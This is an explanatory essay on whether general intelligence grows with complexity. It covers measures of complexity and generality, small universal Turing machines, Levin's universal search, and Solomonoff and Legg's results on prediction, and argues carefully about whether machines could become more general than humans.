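# Whether General Intelligence Is a Matter of Complexity, and Whether Humans Remain the Most General Problem-Solvers

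## What it means to say that general intelligence depends on complexity

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds that neither evolution nor a designer prepared the solver for. Humans show far more of it than other animals do, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have tried to build machines that have it since the 1950s. A popular explanation for the human lead is that the range of problems a system can solve depends on its complexity, and no other problem-solver has been as complex as a human brain.

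The explanation also yields a prediction. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The range of problems that a system can solve grows with the system's complexity.
2. Human brains have so far been the most complex problem-solvers in existence.
3. Machines will become far more complex than human brains.
4. Therefore humans will not remain the most general problem-solvers.

The premise about range and complexity carries most of the weight, and people who accept it do not all accept the same thing.

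### Four claims in one premise

Some hold a necessity claim, that a very general problem-solver must be complex. Others hold a sufficiency claim, that enough complexity produces generality whatever the design. According to the threshold claim, generality appears at a critical level of complexity, after which nothing more general is possible. According to the degree claim, there is no such level, generality keeps rising with complexity, and the human brain is not the upper limit.

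Only the degree claim leads to the conclusion that machines could become more general than humans. If only the necessity claim is true, machines as general as humans would have to be complex, but further complexity might not make them more general. The sufficiency claim implies that complex machines would reach the human range, but it leaves open whether a wider range exists. If the threshold claim is true and humans are already past the threshold, the conclusion is false, because machines could match humans but never surpass them.

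If the threshold claim is false, and generality has no ceiling at the human level, then something more general than a human is possible. This premise is weaker than the degree claim, however, and builders might have to reach that greater generality through better design rather than more complexity.

Two online posts defend the threshold claim. The post *why do people think humans are stupid* says: "Once you make the jump to universality, there's nowhere higher to jump to." It allows that a superintelligence might think faster than a person, hold more in working memory and attend to more at once. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* also separates differences in quantity from differences in kind. It grants that some systems may be too big to fit into a human head, but treats this as a limit of quantity that pen and paper help with, and calls human thought "universally capable"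 in kind. This view is modeled on computing, where Alan Turing and John von Neumann each described a point at which a simple machine gains an open-ended range.

Both camps expect machines to be faster and to have larger memories. They disagree about whether speed and memory can ever let a solver handle new kinds of problems, or only solve the same kinds sooner.

### Three measures of complexity

An argument of this form is valid only if "complex" means the same thing in every premise. At least three measures of complexity are in common use, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

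Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces an object or system. Component count is the number of working parts, such as neurons, synapses or the adjustable parameters of an AI model. The amount of computation is the number of elementary steps a system carries out.

The digits of pi show how much these can differ. A team from the technology site StorageReview computed 314 trillion of them by running one server nonstop for nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). The server had 384 processor cores, according to the software's home page, Numberworld's *y-cruncher*. A single core working at the same rate would have needed about 115 years. The digits take up about 130 terabytes when packed tightly.

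And yet their description length is tiny. The previous record, of 300 trillion digits, came from the Chudnovsky algorithm, as Guinness World Records' *Most accurate value of pi* notes, and that algorithm rests on a formula that fits on one line. A programmer can turn it into a program of a dozen lines or so. About fifty further bits tell the program where to stop. (The software that set the record is much longer than a dozen lines because its author wrote it for speed. A shorter program would print the same digits and take longer over it.)

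The number of components can change without affecting the digits or the length of the recipe. For example, one core with enough storage could replace the 384 cores.

If 314 trillion digits came from rolls of a ten-sided die instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than the digits themselves would reproduce them. Their description length would be around a thousand trillion bits, which makes them vastly more complex than the digits of pi by that measure, but reproducing them would take no work beyond copying. The digits of pi are far more complex when measured by the computation needed to get from the shortest description to the finished object. Charles Bennett named this quantity logical depth, and Wolfram Science, the online edition of Stephen Wolfram's book on simple programs, lists it among several attempts to define complexity.

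The same thing happens with the systems the argument is about. Engineers can write the training code of a language model in a few thousand lines, but the finished model has billions of parameters and its training takes an enormous number of steps. Calling such a model "more complex than a brain" therefore means nothing definite until we name the measure. Someone who supports the premise about brains by counting neurons and the premise about machines by counting operations is using "complexity" in two different senses.

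There are more measures of complexity than these three. Gell-Mann and Lloyd think it would take a great many quantities to capture everything people mean by the word. Their own candidate, effective complexity, is the length of a compressed description of an object's regularities, excluding anything random. The dice digits have almost no effective complexity, which makes this measure closer to ordinary usage than K.

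Deacon and Koutroufinis (2012) raise a sharper objection in *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth*. They argue that brains differ from computers in how convoluted their internal causes are and how their dynamics are layered in a hierarchy. In their view, the usual measures of complexity (number of elements, number of operations and difficulty of generation) do not capture this difference. If they are right, a machine could overtake the brain on all three measures and still lack the relevant complexity. However, their subject is why brains have experience and computers apparently do not, so applying the objection to problem-solving requires a further argument.

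### Generality and capability

Generality is how many different kinds of problem a system can solve, up to a stated level of difficulty. It differs from capability, which is the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, whether they are of one kind or many. People often treat the two as the same, but a chess computer is highly capable without being general, because it solves difficult problems of only one kind.

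Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, quantified this distinction. They measure a problem's difficulty, h, either from the task itself, such as the size of a maze or the number of smells to remember, or from how well other solvers did. For each agent, they plot ψ(h), the share of problems of difficulty h that the agent solves, and call the resulting plot the agent characteristic curve.

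Capability is the area under that curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality is a matter of the curve's shape. A perfectly general agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its curve is a single step down. To measure the distance from that ideal, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compute a second quantity, which gives more weight to success at high difficulty:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

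For a perfect step, M is exactly Ψ²/2. Any success that moves from easy problems to hard ones pushes M above that value. The excess gives the spread, S, and generality is its reciprocal:

S = √(2M − Ψ²),  Γ = 1/S

Four imaginary agents take a test that has five levels of difficulty, each one unit wide, with ten tasks at each level.

| Agent | Solved at levels 1 to 5 | Total | Capability Ψ | Spread S | Generality Γ |
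|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0 | 30 | 3 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 3 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| C | 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 3 | 3.46 | 0.29 |
| D | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

A, B and C each solve thirty tasks and have the same capability, so an average score would not distinguish them. Only A is general up to level three, because it solves every task in the test at those levels, whatever its kind. B fails four in ten tasks even at the easiest level, though it solves twelve hard tasks that A cannot. C does well on hard tasks but fails easy ones, and it has the lowest generality possible for this capability.

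B's curve alone doesn't show whether B fails systematically at one kind of task, like an agent in the 2021 paper's illustration that gets every problem in one domain wrong, or is unreliable at everything. An earlier report, Hernández-Orallo (2018, *I.G*), deals with this by counting a task as solved only if the agent can be expected to succeed at it often enough, which removes failures by chance.

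*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) applies the idea to language models, arguing that evaluators should measure generality instead of "intelligence". It rightly points out that two models with the same average score may differ completely if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. But its formula, which it credits to the 2021 paper, differs from the definition given there. It measures how far the difficulties of the solved tasks spread around their own average. By that formula A and C are equally general, with a spread of 1.5 each, although A solves the three easiest levels and C the three hardest. The original definition is therefore the better one to use.

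### What the measurements found

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their metric to people, animals and computer programs. They gave 496 people a set of 23 perceptual mazes, and compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, in which the solver continues or completes a sequence of letters. For other tests they reanalysed existing data on rats, macaques, apes, image classifiers, video-game players and chess programs. To compare tests with different difficulty scales, they converted generality to a range from −1, the worst possible, to +1, a perfect step. An agent whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, like B, scores 0.

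| Test | Who took it | Mean generality (−1 to +1) | Correlation of generality with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 types of neural network | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for odours | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 machine-learning classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
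| Atari games, against a human reference | 23 AI systems | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate cognition battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Generality and capability can differ, most clearly on letter series. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most people, because they solved some hard series that followed this pattern and missed simple series that followed another. On a set of simple reinforcement-learning tasks, where an agent learns from rewards, elementary learning programs matched people in capability and were more general.

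Capability and generality are only weakly correlated in most of the tests. The correlation is very strong in object recognition, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suspect that this is due to the test's set-up, which covered only a narrow range of difficulty. The correlation is negative for the iris flowers, but becomes slightly positive (0.11) with a different measure of difficulty. They also checked whether generality falls off among the most capable, and found no real support for it.

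According to the study, the results together suggest that humans tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. This is a fair reading of data from 2021 and earlier, but those AI systems are now old, and several of the tests contain only one type of task. Generality on a maze test, for example, means coping with all sorts of mazes, which is much narrower than coping with all sorts of problems. The study also didn't plot generality against neurons, parameters or description length, so it provides a way to test the claim that generality increases with complexity but doesn't carry out that test.

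### Why "most general" needs a stated difficulty

Agent D in the worked example solves only the ten easiest tasks, but its generality is infinite, the same as A's. This follows from the definition, because shifting a curve toward harder tasks and filling in the easy end raises capability without changing generality. Two example curves in Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report show this with less extreme numbers. Their capabilities are 10.50 and 14.51, and both have a generality of 3.98.

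A weak agent can therefore be as general as a strong one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider this a merit, and for their purposes it is. They ask whether we can imagine an assistant that does a very wide range of simple things and nothing else, and in 2021 they described large language models as reasonably good at "a wide range of very simple tasks". They also suggest that such agents should exist because easy problems take fewer resources to solve, so a solver with a small brain or little energy gains most by covering the easy problems of every kind before it tries hard ones of any kind.

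This is awkward for the argument about complexity. If generality meant only the shape of the curve, a very small system could already be as general as possible. The necessity claim would then be false, and extra complexity could add capability but not generality. The premise that range grows with complexity makes sense only at a fixed difficulty. It then means that a system can solve more kinds of problem at level five, say, as it becomes more complex.

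The area under the curve also depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. As the 2018 report points out, replacing difficulty with its logarithm changes the area, even though the problems stay in the same order.

Majumdar (2026) goes much further in *The Relativity of AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine about as general as a person.) Majumdar argues that anyone who calls a system general has to specify a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring, and a budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tools. Without these, the claim is undefined, which is worse than false. A system can also stop counting as general after a slight change in the mix of tasks, if the new mix includes tasks on which its performance collapses. Majumdar applies the same standard to people, whose abilities fit a narrow natural and cultural environment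 and who fail at large sums that any calculator can do.

This argument is persuasive against absolute claims, but it does not rule out every comparison. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in a family, with the same budget, it scores at least as well under every mix of those tasks. That standard is hard to meet, because a machine has not overtaken people everywhere if they still do better at even one kind of problem.

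The scales in practical use take the shortcut of measuring generality in human terms. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI systems, sets out two five-step scales. One, by Morris and colleagues, rates a system by its minimum performance across tasks. The other, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, rates an agent by the number and diversity of tasks it masters. It starts with a single specialty, such as one game, and its fourth step is success across "the majority of human cognitive task domains". Measuring in human terms is useful for judging how close a machine has come to the human range, but much less useful for asking whether a wider range exists.

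### The falcon and the whale

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state the degree view plainly in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon can dive through the air at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface of the sea, but neither would survive trying to do what the other does. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed, although their ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to the versatility of human minds rather than to an instinct for building such vehicles.

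They think generality "admits of degrees", including in machines. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not even play checkers. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, belongs to a more general family of programs. A variant of its algorithm went on to break records in chess and play Atari video games, though none of these programs could fetch milk from a shop.

The example is good evidence that humans are more general than falcons, whales and chess computers, but it gives less support to the argument about the future. Someone who accepts the threshold claim can accept the whole example, since they can say that range differs by degrees among systems below the threshold and that humans are above it. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show a shortfall in humans themselves. They point out that people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of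 the game. A defender of the threshold will answer that a time limit is a limit of quantity, and that a patient person could work through a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper. Both sides are right about the facts, because the human range looks complete only when time is unlimited. Since real problems usually come with a deadline, whether machines will overtake people depends on how the two compare under a time limit.

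Yudkowsky and Soares write that no mature formal theory of generality exists, and that they cannot say how to count environments and challenges in a way that would make their own description exact. A note on the page does mention a formal definition of universal intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest looking at how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. For example, a driver who memorises the route to each shop in a new town may be quicker on those routes, but a driver who studies the map can find her way anywhere. François Chollet's definition of intelligence similarly emphasises learning efficiency, or how little data or practice a system needs to acquire a new skill. The 2021 measurements tested skills that the subjects already had, so they barely measured this aspect of generality.

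Another difficulty with the falcon and the whale is that no single person ever built a submarine. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online post, observes that humans with computers, and humans in societies and organisations, come closer to general intelligence than individual humans do. An unaided person would drown in the deep sea, just as a falcon would. The record that Yudkowsky and Soares describe belongs to people with tools, libraries and a division of labour, and much of the complexity behind it lies outside any one brain. Comparing human generality with a machine's therefore requires deciding whether the human side is a person alone, a person with a computer, or a whole civilisation.

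## Small universal computers: unlimited range from very simple machines

The threshold claim goes back to around 1950, when John von Neumann and Alan Turing each suggested that something changes in a machine or a mind at a critical size. Computer scientists have since shown that a machine with a table of just 22 instructions can run every program.

### Two thresholds from around 1950

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book based on lectures from the late 1940s, von Neumann starts from two observations that seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, because a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the rules for assembling it. By this reasoning, machines can only build simpler machines. Yet living things descend from ancestors much simpler than themselves.

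He concluded that "complication is degenerative below a certain minimum level". Machines below that level can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build others at least as complex as themselves, and these can build still more complex ones. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts, if the parts are simple and come in one or two dozen kinds, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

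This threshold applies to building things, not to solving problems. It also implies no upper limit, since von Neumann expected machines past the threshold to produce others "of higher potentialities". That expectation is closer to the degree claim than to the threshold claim.

However, von Neumann used "complication" in two senses. He defined it as the ability to do difficult and involved things, but when he needed a number he counted parts. In the first sense, it is true by definition that more complicated machines can do more. That claim could be false only if "complication" means the number of parts.

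Turing (1950) compared minds with atomic piles, as early nuclear reactors were called. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him "very definitely subcritical". This puts the critical point within the human population instead of between humans and other animals. Turing offered the passage as a recitation "tending to produce belief", not as a proof.

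### How a universal machine works

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, a small number of internal states, and a table of instructions. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head and finds the table entry for that symbol and the machine's current state. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If the table has no entry, the machine stops.

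An ordinary table does one job, such as adding two numbers. Turing showed in 1936 that a single table can do the jobs of all the others. The user writes a coded copy of another machine's table on the tape, followed by that machine's input. The universal machine then repeatedly finds the coded instruction that applies and carries it out on the input. Modern computers work on the same principle, which is why one phone can play chess and draw maps.

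This property is called computational universality, and a machine either has it or doesn't. As far as anyone knows, a universal machine can compute anything that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both appeal to this fact in their arguments about how general people are.

A universal machine can solve every problem that some program can solve, but there are problems that no program can solve. Turing also proved, for example, that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

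### How little is needed

Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal Turing machine could be, measuring size as the number of states times the number of symbols. *Small universal Turing machines* (Rogozhin, 1996) describes seven very small ones. The one with the fewest instructions has four states and six symbols, and uses 22 of the 24 possible instructions. *Yurii Rogozhin's Contributions to the Field of Small Universal Turing Machines* (Woods and Neary, 2015) reports that one other machine had since matched that number and none had used fewer.

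Rogozhin kept the table short by having the machine simulate a 2-tag system, which is simpler than a Turing machine. A 2-tag system rewrites a string of letters using a rule for each letter. At each step it reads the first letter, adds the word assigned to that letter to the end of the string, and deletes the first two letters. Suppose that A adds BAC, B adds A, and C means stop. Starting from BAA, the string becomes AA, then BAC, then CA, where the process stops because the first letter is C. John Cocke and Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that 2-tag systems can simulate any Turing machine.

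Rogozhin's machines keep the coded rules on the left of the tape and the coded string on the right. They repeat a cycle of three stages:

1. The head uses the length of the first letter's code to count its way to the matching rule, and removes the first two letters.
2. It copies the rule's word to the right-hand end of the string.
3. It restores the marks that it changed along the way.

Such a machine has a very short description. Each of the 24 places in its table can hold one of 48 instructions or be empty, so about 135 bits can specify the whole table to a reader who knows the format. A 17-character password stored as plain text is about the same length.

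Universal computers can also have very few components. Neary and Woods (2011) report in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that Hava Siegelmann and Maurice Margenstern designed a universal network of nine artificial neurons, each of a more elaborate type than usual.

For decades these machines looked very slow, because the known way of simulating a Turing machine with a tag system took exponentially many steps. Neary and Woods found a much faster way, which lets Rogozhin's machine carry out a t-step computation in at most on the order of t⁴(log t)² steps. For a thousand steps, that is around 10¹⁴, ignoring constant factors. Machines with somewhat larger tables need only about t² steps, or a million in this example, but they cannot compute anything that Rogozhin's machine cannot.

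### Rule 110

Rule 110 is simpler still. It is a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors:

| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

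The bottom row is the number 110 in binary, so the rule takes eight bits. Stephen Wolfram conjectured that it was universal, and Matthew Cook proved it. In Cook's construction, small patterns move along the row and collide, and the collisions carry out the steps of a variant of the tag system. The row must start with one fixed pattern repeated forever to the left of the input and another repeated forever to the right. Computer scientists call a system that needs infinite repeating patterns like these weakly universal.

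One can reasonably doubt that such a system does the computing, because someone has to translate the program into a starting pattern and translate the result back. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) point out that a complicated enough translator could do all the interesting computation itself. They therefore require the translation to be computationally simpler than the computation credited to the system. They checked every link in the proof for Rule 110 and found that it meets this requirement, since the translation time grows only polynomially.

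Small universal computers also show that universality differs from von Neumann's threshold. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine contained a universal computer, so it was natural to suppose that any universal system could support self-reproduction. Cotler and colleagues constructed a cellular automaton that can run any program but in which no active pattern can multiply. Each computing head marks the cells it has visited, and any other head that meets those marks halts, so no information passes between heads.

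### The dispute over the two-state machine

The smallest Turing machine considered here has two states and three symbols. Wolfram Science lists it as number 596440 out of just under three million machines of that size. Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether it is universal, and Alex Smith, a 20-year-old from Birmingham, England, won it in 2007. The journal version is *Universality of Wolfram's 2, 3 Turing Machine* (Smith, 2020).

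Smith first showed that the machine can carry out any finite computation, then extended the proof to computations of unlimited length. The extension needs an infinite starting pattern that never repeats. Wolfram recalls in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that an early draft had not quite proved universality, because it in effect needed a separate universal computer to set up each program.

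The revised proof was controversial too. In *Smallest universal machine* (2007), Vaughan Pratt of Stanford quotes Martin Davis, a member of the prize committee, as writing that as far as he knew no member had ruled on the proof's validity. Pratt's own concern was that a simple-looking starting pattern can supply computing power that the machine lacks. In *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy* (2007), he describes a class of machines that read the tape but never write on it. According to Pratt, none of them is universal on a repeating pattern, but some become universal if the tape has black squares at positions 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on.

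Smith answered that a simple, non-universal procedure can produce his pattern, and that the machine then runs without anyone restarting it. This fits the spirit of the requirement that the translation be simpler than the computation. But the pattern has to fill the whole tape before the machine starts, which earlier definitions of universality did not allow.

| System | Size of the rules | Bits to write them down | What the tape or row holds besides the program and input |
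|---|---|---|---|
| Rogozhin's machine | 4 states, 6 symbols | About 135 | Blank squares |
| Neary and Woods' smallest two-state machine | 2 states, 4 symbols | 32 | A repeating pattern on each side |
| Smith's machine | 2 states, 3 symbols | About 22 | An infinite pattern that never repeats |
| Rule 110 | 8 cases | 8 | A repeating pattern on each side |

Where the threshold lies therefore depends on the definition. According to Rogozhin, Liudmila Pavlotskaya proved in unpublished work that no two-state, three-symbol machine is universal in the standard sense, which requires a blank tape and a machine that halts. This does not contradict Smith's result, because Smith's machine does not use a blank tape or halt. In 2015 there were still 39 combinations of states and symbols for which nobody knew whether a standard universal machine exists. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought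 in the 1950s that people would learn something about the nature of computation from the smallest universal machine. He later wrote about that hope with regret, in a comment that Aaronson relays in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*.

None of this affects the argument about complexity. Even if we reject both Smith's proof and Rule 110, we still have Rogozhin's machine, which takes only 135 bits to describe.

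### Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence

Wolfram draws a much larger conclusion in his principle of computational equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple have the same computing power, and that no process has more. In *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007), he calls it "a fairly bold hypothesis" and says he looked for small universal machines partly to test one of its predictions, that very simple rules can be universal.

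In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram applies his principle of computational equivalence to intelligence. He argues that if a brain and a turbulent fluid perform equally sophisticated computations, no abstract feature separates intelligence from the rest of nature. In his view, its particular history and purposes distinguish human thinking. This is an extreme form of the threshold claim, because the critical level is so low that storms and seashell patterns may already be past it.

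The small machines confirm the prediction but are weak evidence for the principle as a whole, because they show only that some simple systems are universal, while the principle is about almost all systems that behave in a complicated way. Pratt also noted in the same online discussion that the principle gets weaker as the definition of universality gets looser. If a clever enough starting pattern could make any machine count as universal, saying that most systems are universal would mean very little.

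Even if the principle is true, a storm cannot do bookkeeping, because nobody knows how to put a bookkeeping program into it or read the answer out. Generality depends on the problems a system actually solves, so a storm and an accountant are not equally general, even if they are equal by some other measure.

### Someone must supply the program

Rogozhin's machine has the same limitation as the storm, though in a milder form. With an empty tape, its capability on any test is zero. It can play chess or add numbers only if someone writes a program for the task. The machine's ability to run any program therefore doesn't mean it can solve any problem without a programmer.

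In the 1950 paper, Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He expected 10⁹ bits of storage to be enough to play it satisfactorily and thought existing machines were probably fast enough. "The problem is mainly one of programming," he wrote. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years. Their program would be about a billion digits long, roughly seven million times the length of Rogozhin's table. If the estimate is anywhere near right, most of the description length saved by simplifying the machine has to go into the program.

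But Turing hoped to avoid writing all of it. He suggested programming something like a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism", and then teaching it. He described learning as a search for behavior that satisfies the teacher, which could be systematic or random. For example, to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, one can try 51, 52, 53 and so on, or pick numbers at random. He preferred random search for learning, since there are probably many satisfactory solutions and a systematic search may begin with a long stretch that has none.

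### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a systematic search that dispenses with the programmer. It applies to any problem for which a program can check whether a proposed answer is correct, such as finding the factors of a number or a route below a certain length. The method tries all programs, giving more time to the shorter ones:

1. In round k, run every program of up to k bits. A program of length l gets 2^(k−l) steps, so each additional bit halves its share.
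2. Check whatever each program prints, and stop if an answer is correct.
3. Otherwise begin round k + 1, which has twice as many steps.

If no program is the beginning of a longer one, the shares in round k add up to at most 2^k steps. Suppose that a program of length l would find and check the answer in t steps. It gets enough time once k reaches l + log₂ t, rounded up. Adding together all the rounds up to that point gives

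total steps < 4 · 2^l · t

not counting the work of switching between programs. Searching blindly therefore costs a factor of about 2^l compared with having the right program from the start.

This is a stronger result than universality alone. The search is itself a short program, so a small machine running it can solve every problem with checkable answers that any program can solve, without being given a solution method. The factor 2^l stays the same as the problems get bigger, which is why theorists call the method optimal up to a constant.

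But the constant is enormous. For a 100-bit solution program, it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The following table assumes a computer that runs 10¹⁸ steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, and a solution program that needs only a thousand steps. The table leaves out the factor of up to four.

| Length of the solution program | Slowdown, 2^l | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|
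| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10⁹ | About a millionth of a second |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 19 minutes |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 million years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and few useful programs are that short. For a program as long as Turing's estimate, the slowdown factor would have about 300 million digits.

### Range in principle and range in practice

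Small universal computers refute one form of the claim that generality requires complexity. Rogozhin's machine running Levin's search has unlimited range in principle, yet its description is very short. Such range does not require many working parts either, except for memory, since a computation may need a billion squares of tape. But blank tape does nothing by itself, so having many components is not sufficient for generality.

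These machines show that there is a real threshold, but it is the wrong one for comparing humans with machines, because even the chip in a washing machine is past it, given enough memory. Crossing it therefore cannot explain why people solve more kinds of problems than washing machines do, and it gives no reason to think that people solve the most kinds possible.

The comparison changes when there is a deadline. In Levin's search, each correct bit of the solution program that the solver already has halves the search time. With 40 of the 100 bits, the search takes 19 minutes instead of 40 million years. Those bits add to the solver's description length. Faster hardware helps much less, because a computer a billion times faster makes up for only about 30 missing bits.

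These figures are for blind search. A solver that can learn from partial success, or recognize that a new problem resembles an old one, may do far better with the same stored knowledge. The small machines do not settle whether a system needs complexity to solve many kinds of problem within real limits of time and memory, or how much of that complexity better methods could replace.

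## Prediction programs: a proof that the most general ones must be complex

Someone has to write a universal machine's programs, but a program that learns needs less help because it works out from examples what to do next. The simplest form of learning that theorists study is sequence prediction, in which a program reads the start of an endless string of 0s and 1s, predicts the next symbol, is shown the correct one, and predicts again. Harder problems often involve prediction too, since choosing a medical treatment or a chess move requires predicting what will follow.

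In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a version of the necessity claim for such programs. He showed that a program that can learn every sequence up to a certain description length must have roughly that description length itself.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined a predictor that has no such limit. It considers every program that could have printed the symbols seen so far, and gives each program of l bits the weight 2^(−l). Levin's search divides its time among programs in the same proportions. The predictor sets the probability that the next symbol is 1 to the share of the total weight held by programs that print 1 next.

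Suppose only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 13 bits long and continues with 1. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9. This weighting is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

The method predicts extremely well in theory. On any sequence that some program can print, the number of wrong guesses is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length, according to a result cited in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). But no computer can carry out the method, because no general procedure can identify the programs that run forever without printing another symbol. The method's definition takes only a few lines and covers every computable sequence, so the claim that the most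 general predictors must be complex can hold only for predictors that a computer can run.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went from predicting to acting. In their framework an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the environment's description length. An environment whose description is 10 bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

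The weight depends on the length of the environment's description, which may not reflect how hard the environment is. An environment with complicated rules is still easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score, below that of an agent that merely keeps a table of which action has earned the best rewards after each observation. If the table also records the previous step, the agent can learn to alternate between two actions. If the agent considers the sum of the next two rewards instead of only the next one, it can learn to climb a playground slide, where climbing earns nothing but sliding down earns a large reward. Each improved agent handles more environments and needs a slightly longer program. However, Legg and Hutter picked each addition because it was useful, so the series doesn't show that longer programs are more general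 as a rule.

AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible score of any agent. It applies Solomonoff's weights to programs that might be its environment, drops each program that contradicts what it has seen, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is not computable, but Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can get as close to its score as one likes, for instance by storing a table of what AIXI would do in the first k steps. Since no computable agent reaches the top score, for each one there is another that scores higher, although the improvement may be tiny.

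Legg and Hutter declined to estimate the human score. They noted that much of the brain is specialized for input from human sense organs, and wondered whether people would rank very high against some learning algorithms.

### Short predictors can learn long sequences

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually makes no more mistakes.

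Every computable sequence has at least one predictor that learns it, and that predictor need not be much longer than the program that prints the sequence. The predictor counts the symbols so far, runs the printing program and outputs the next symbol as its prediction. This is hardly learning, since the predictor contains the printing program from the start.

A predictor can also be far shorter than the sequences it learns. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by 0s forever has a description length of about a million bits. A program that always guesses 0 gets about half of the random bits wrong and then makes no more mistakes.

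A slightly cleverer program looks for the shortest block whose repetition matches everything seen so far. If the sequence repeats a block of a million random bits, the program almost certainly stops making mistakes soon after the second pass begins. By then its memory holds a million bits that were not in its code. The description length of a short learning program, counting its memory, can therefore grow as it reads data.

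### A sequence that defeats each predictor

Legg next shows how to build, for any computable predictor, a computable sequence on which every guess is wrong. The first symbol is the opposite of the predictor's first guess, and each later symbol is the opposite of its guess given the symbols so far. The program that generates the sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses, so the sequence's description length exceeds the predictor's by at most a small constant.

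As an example, take a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has appeared more often, and guesses 0 when the two are tied.

| Step | Symbols seen | Number of 0s and 1s | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010…, a pattern most children would spot. A predictor that starts with 0 and then guesses the opposite of the last symbol learns it after one mistake. But the same construction defeats that predictor with the sequence 111111…, which the majority-vote predictor learns easily.

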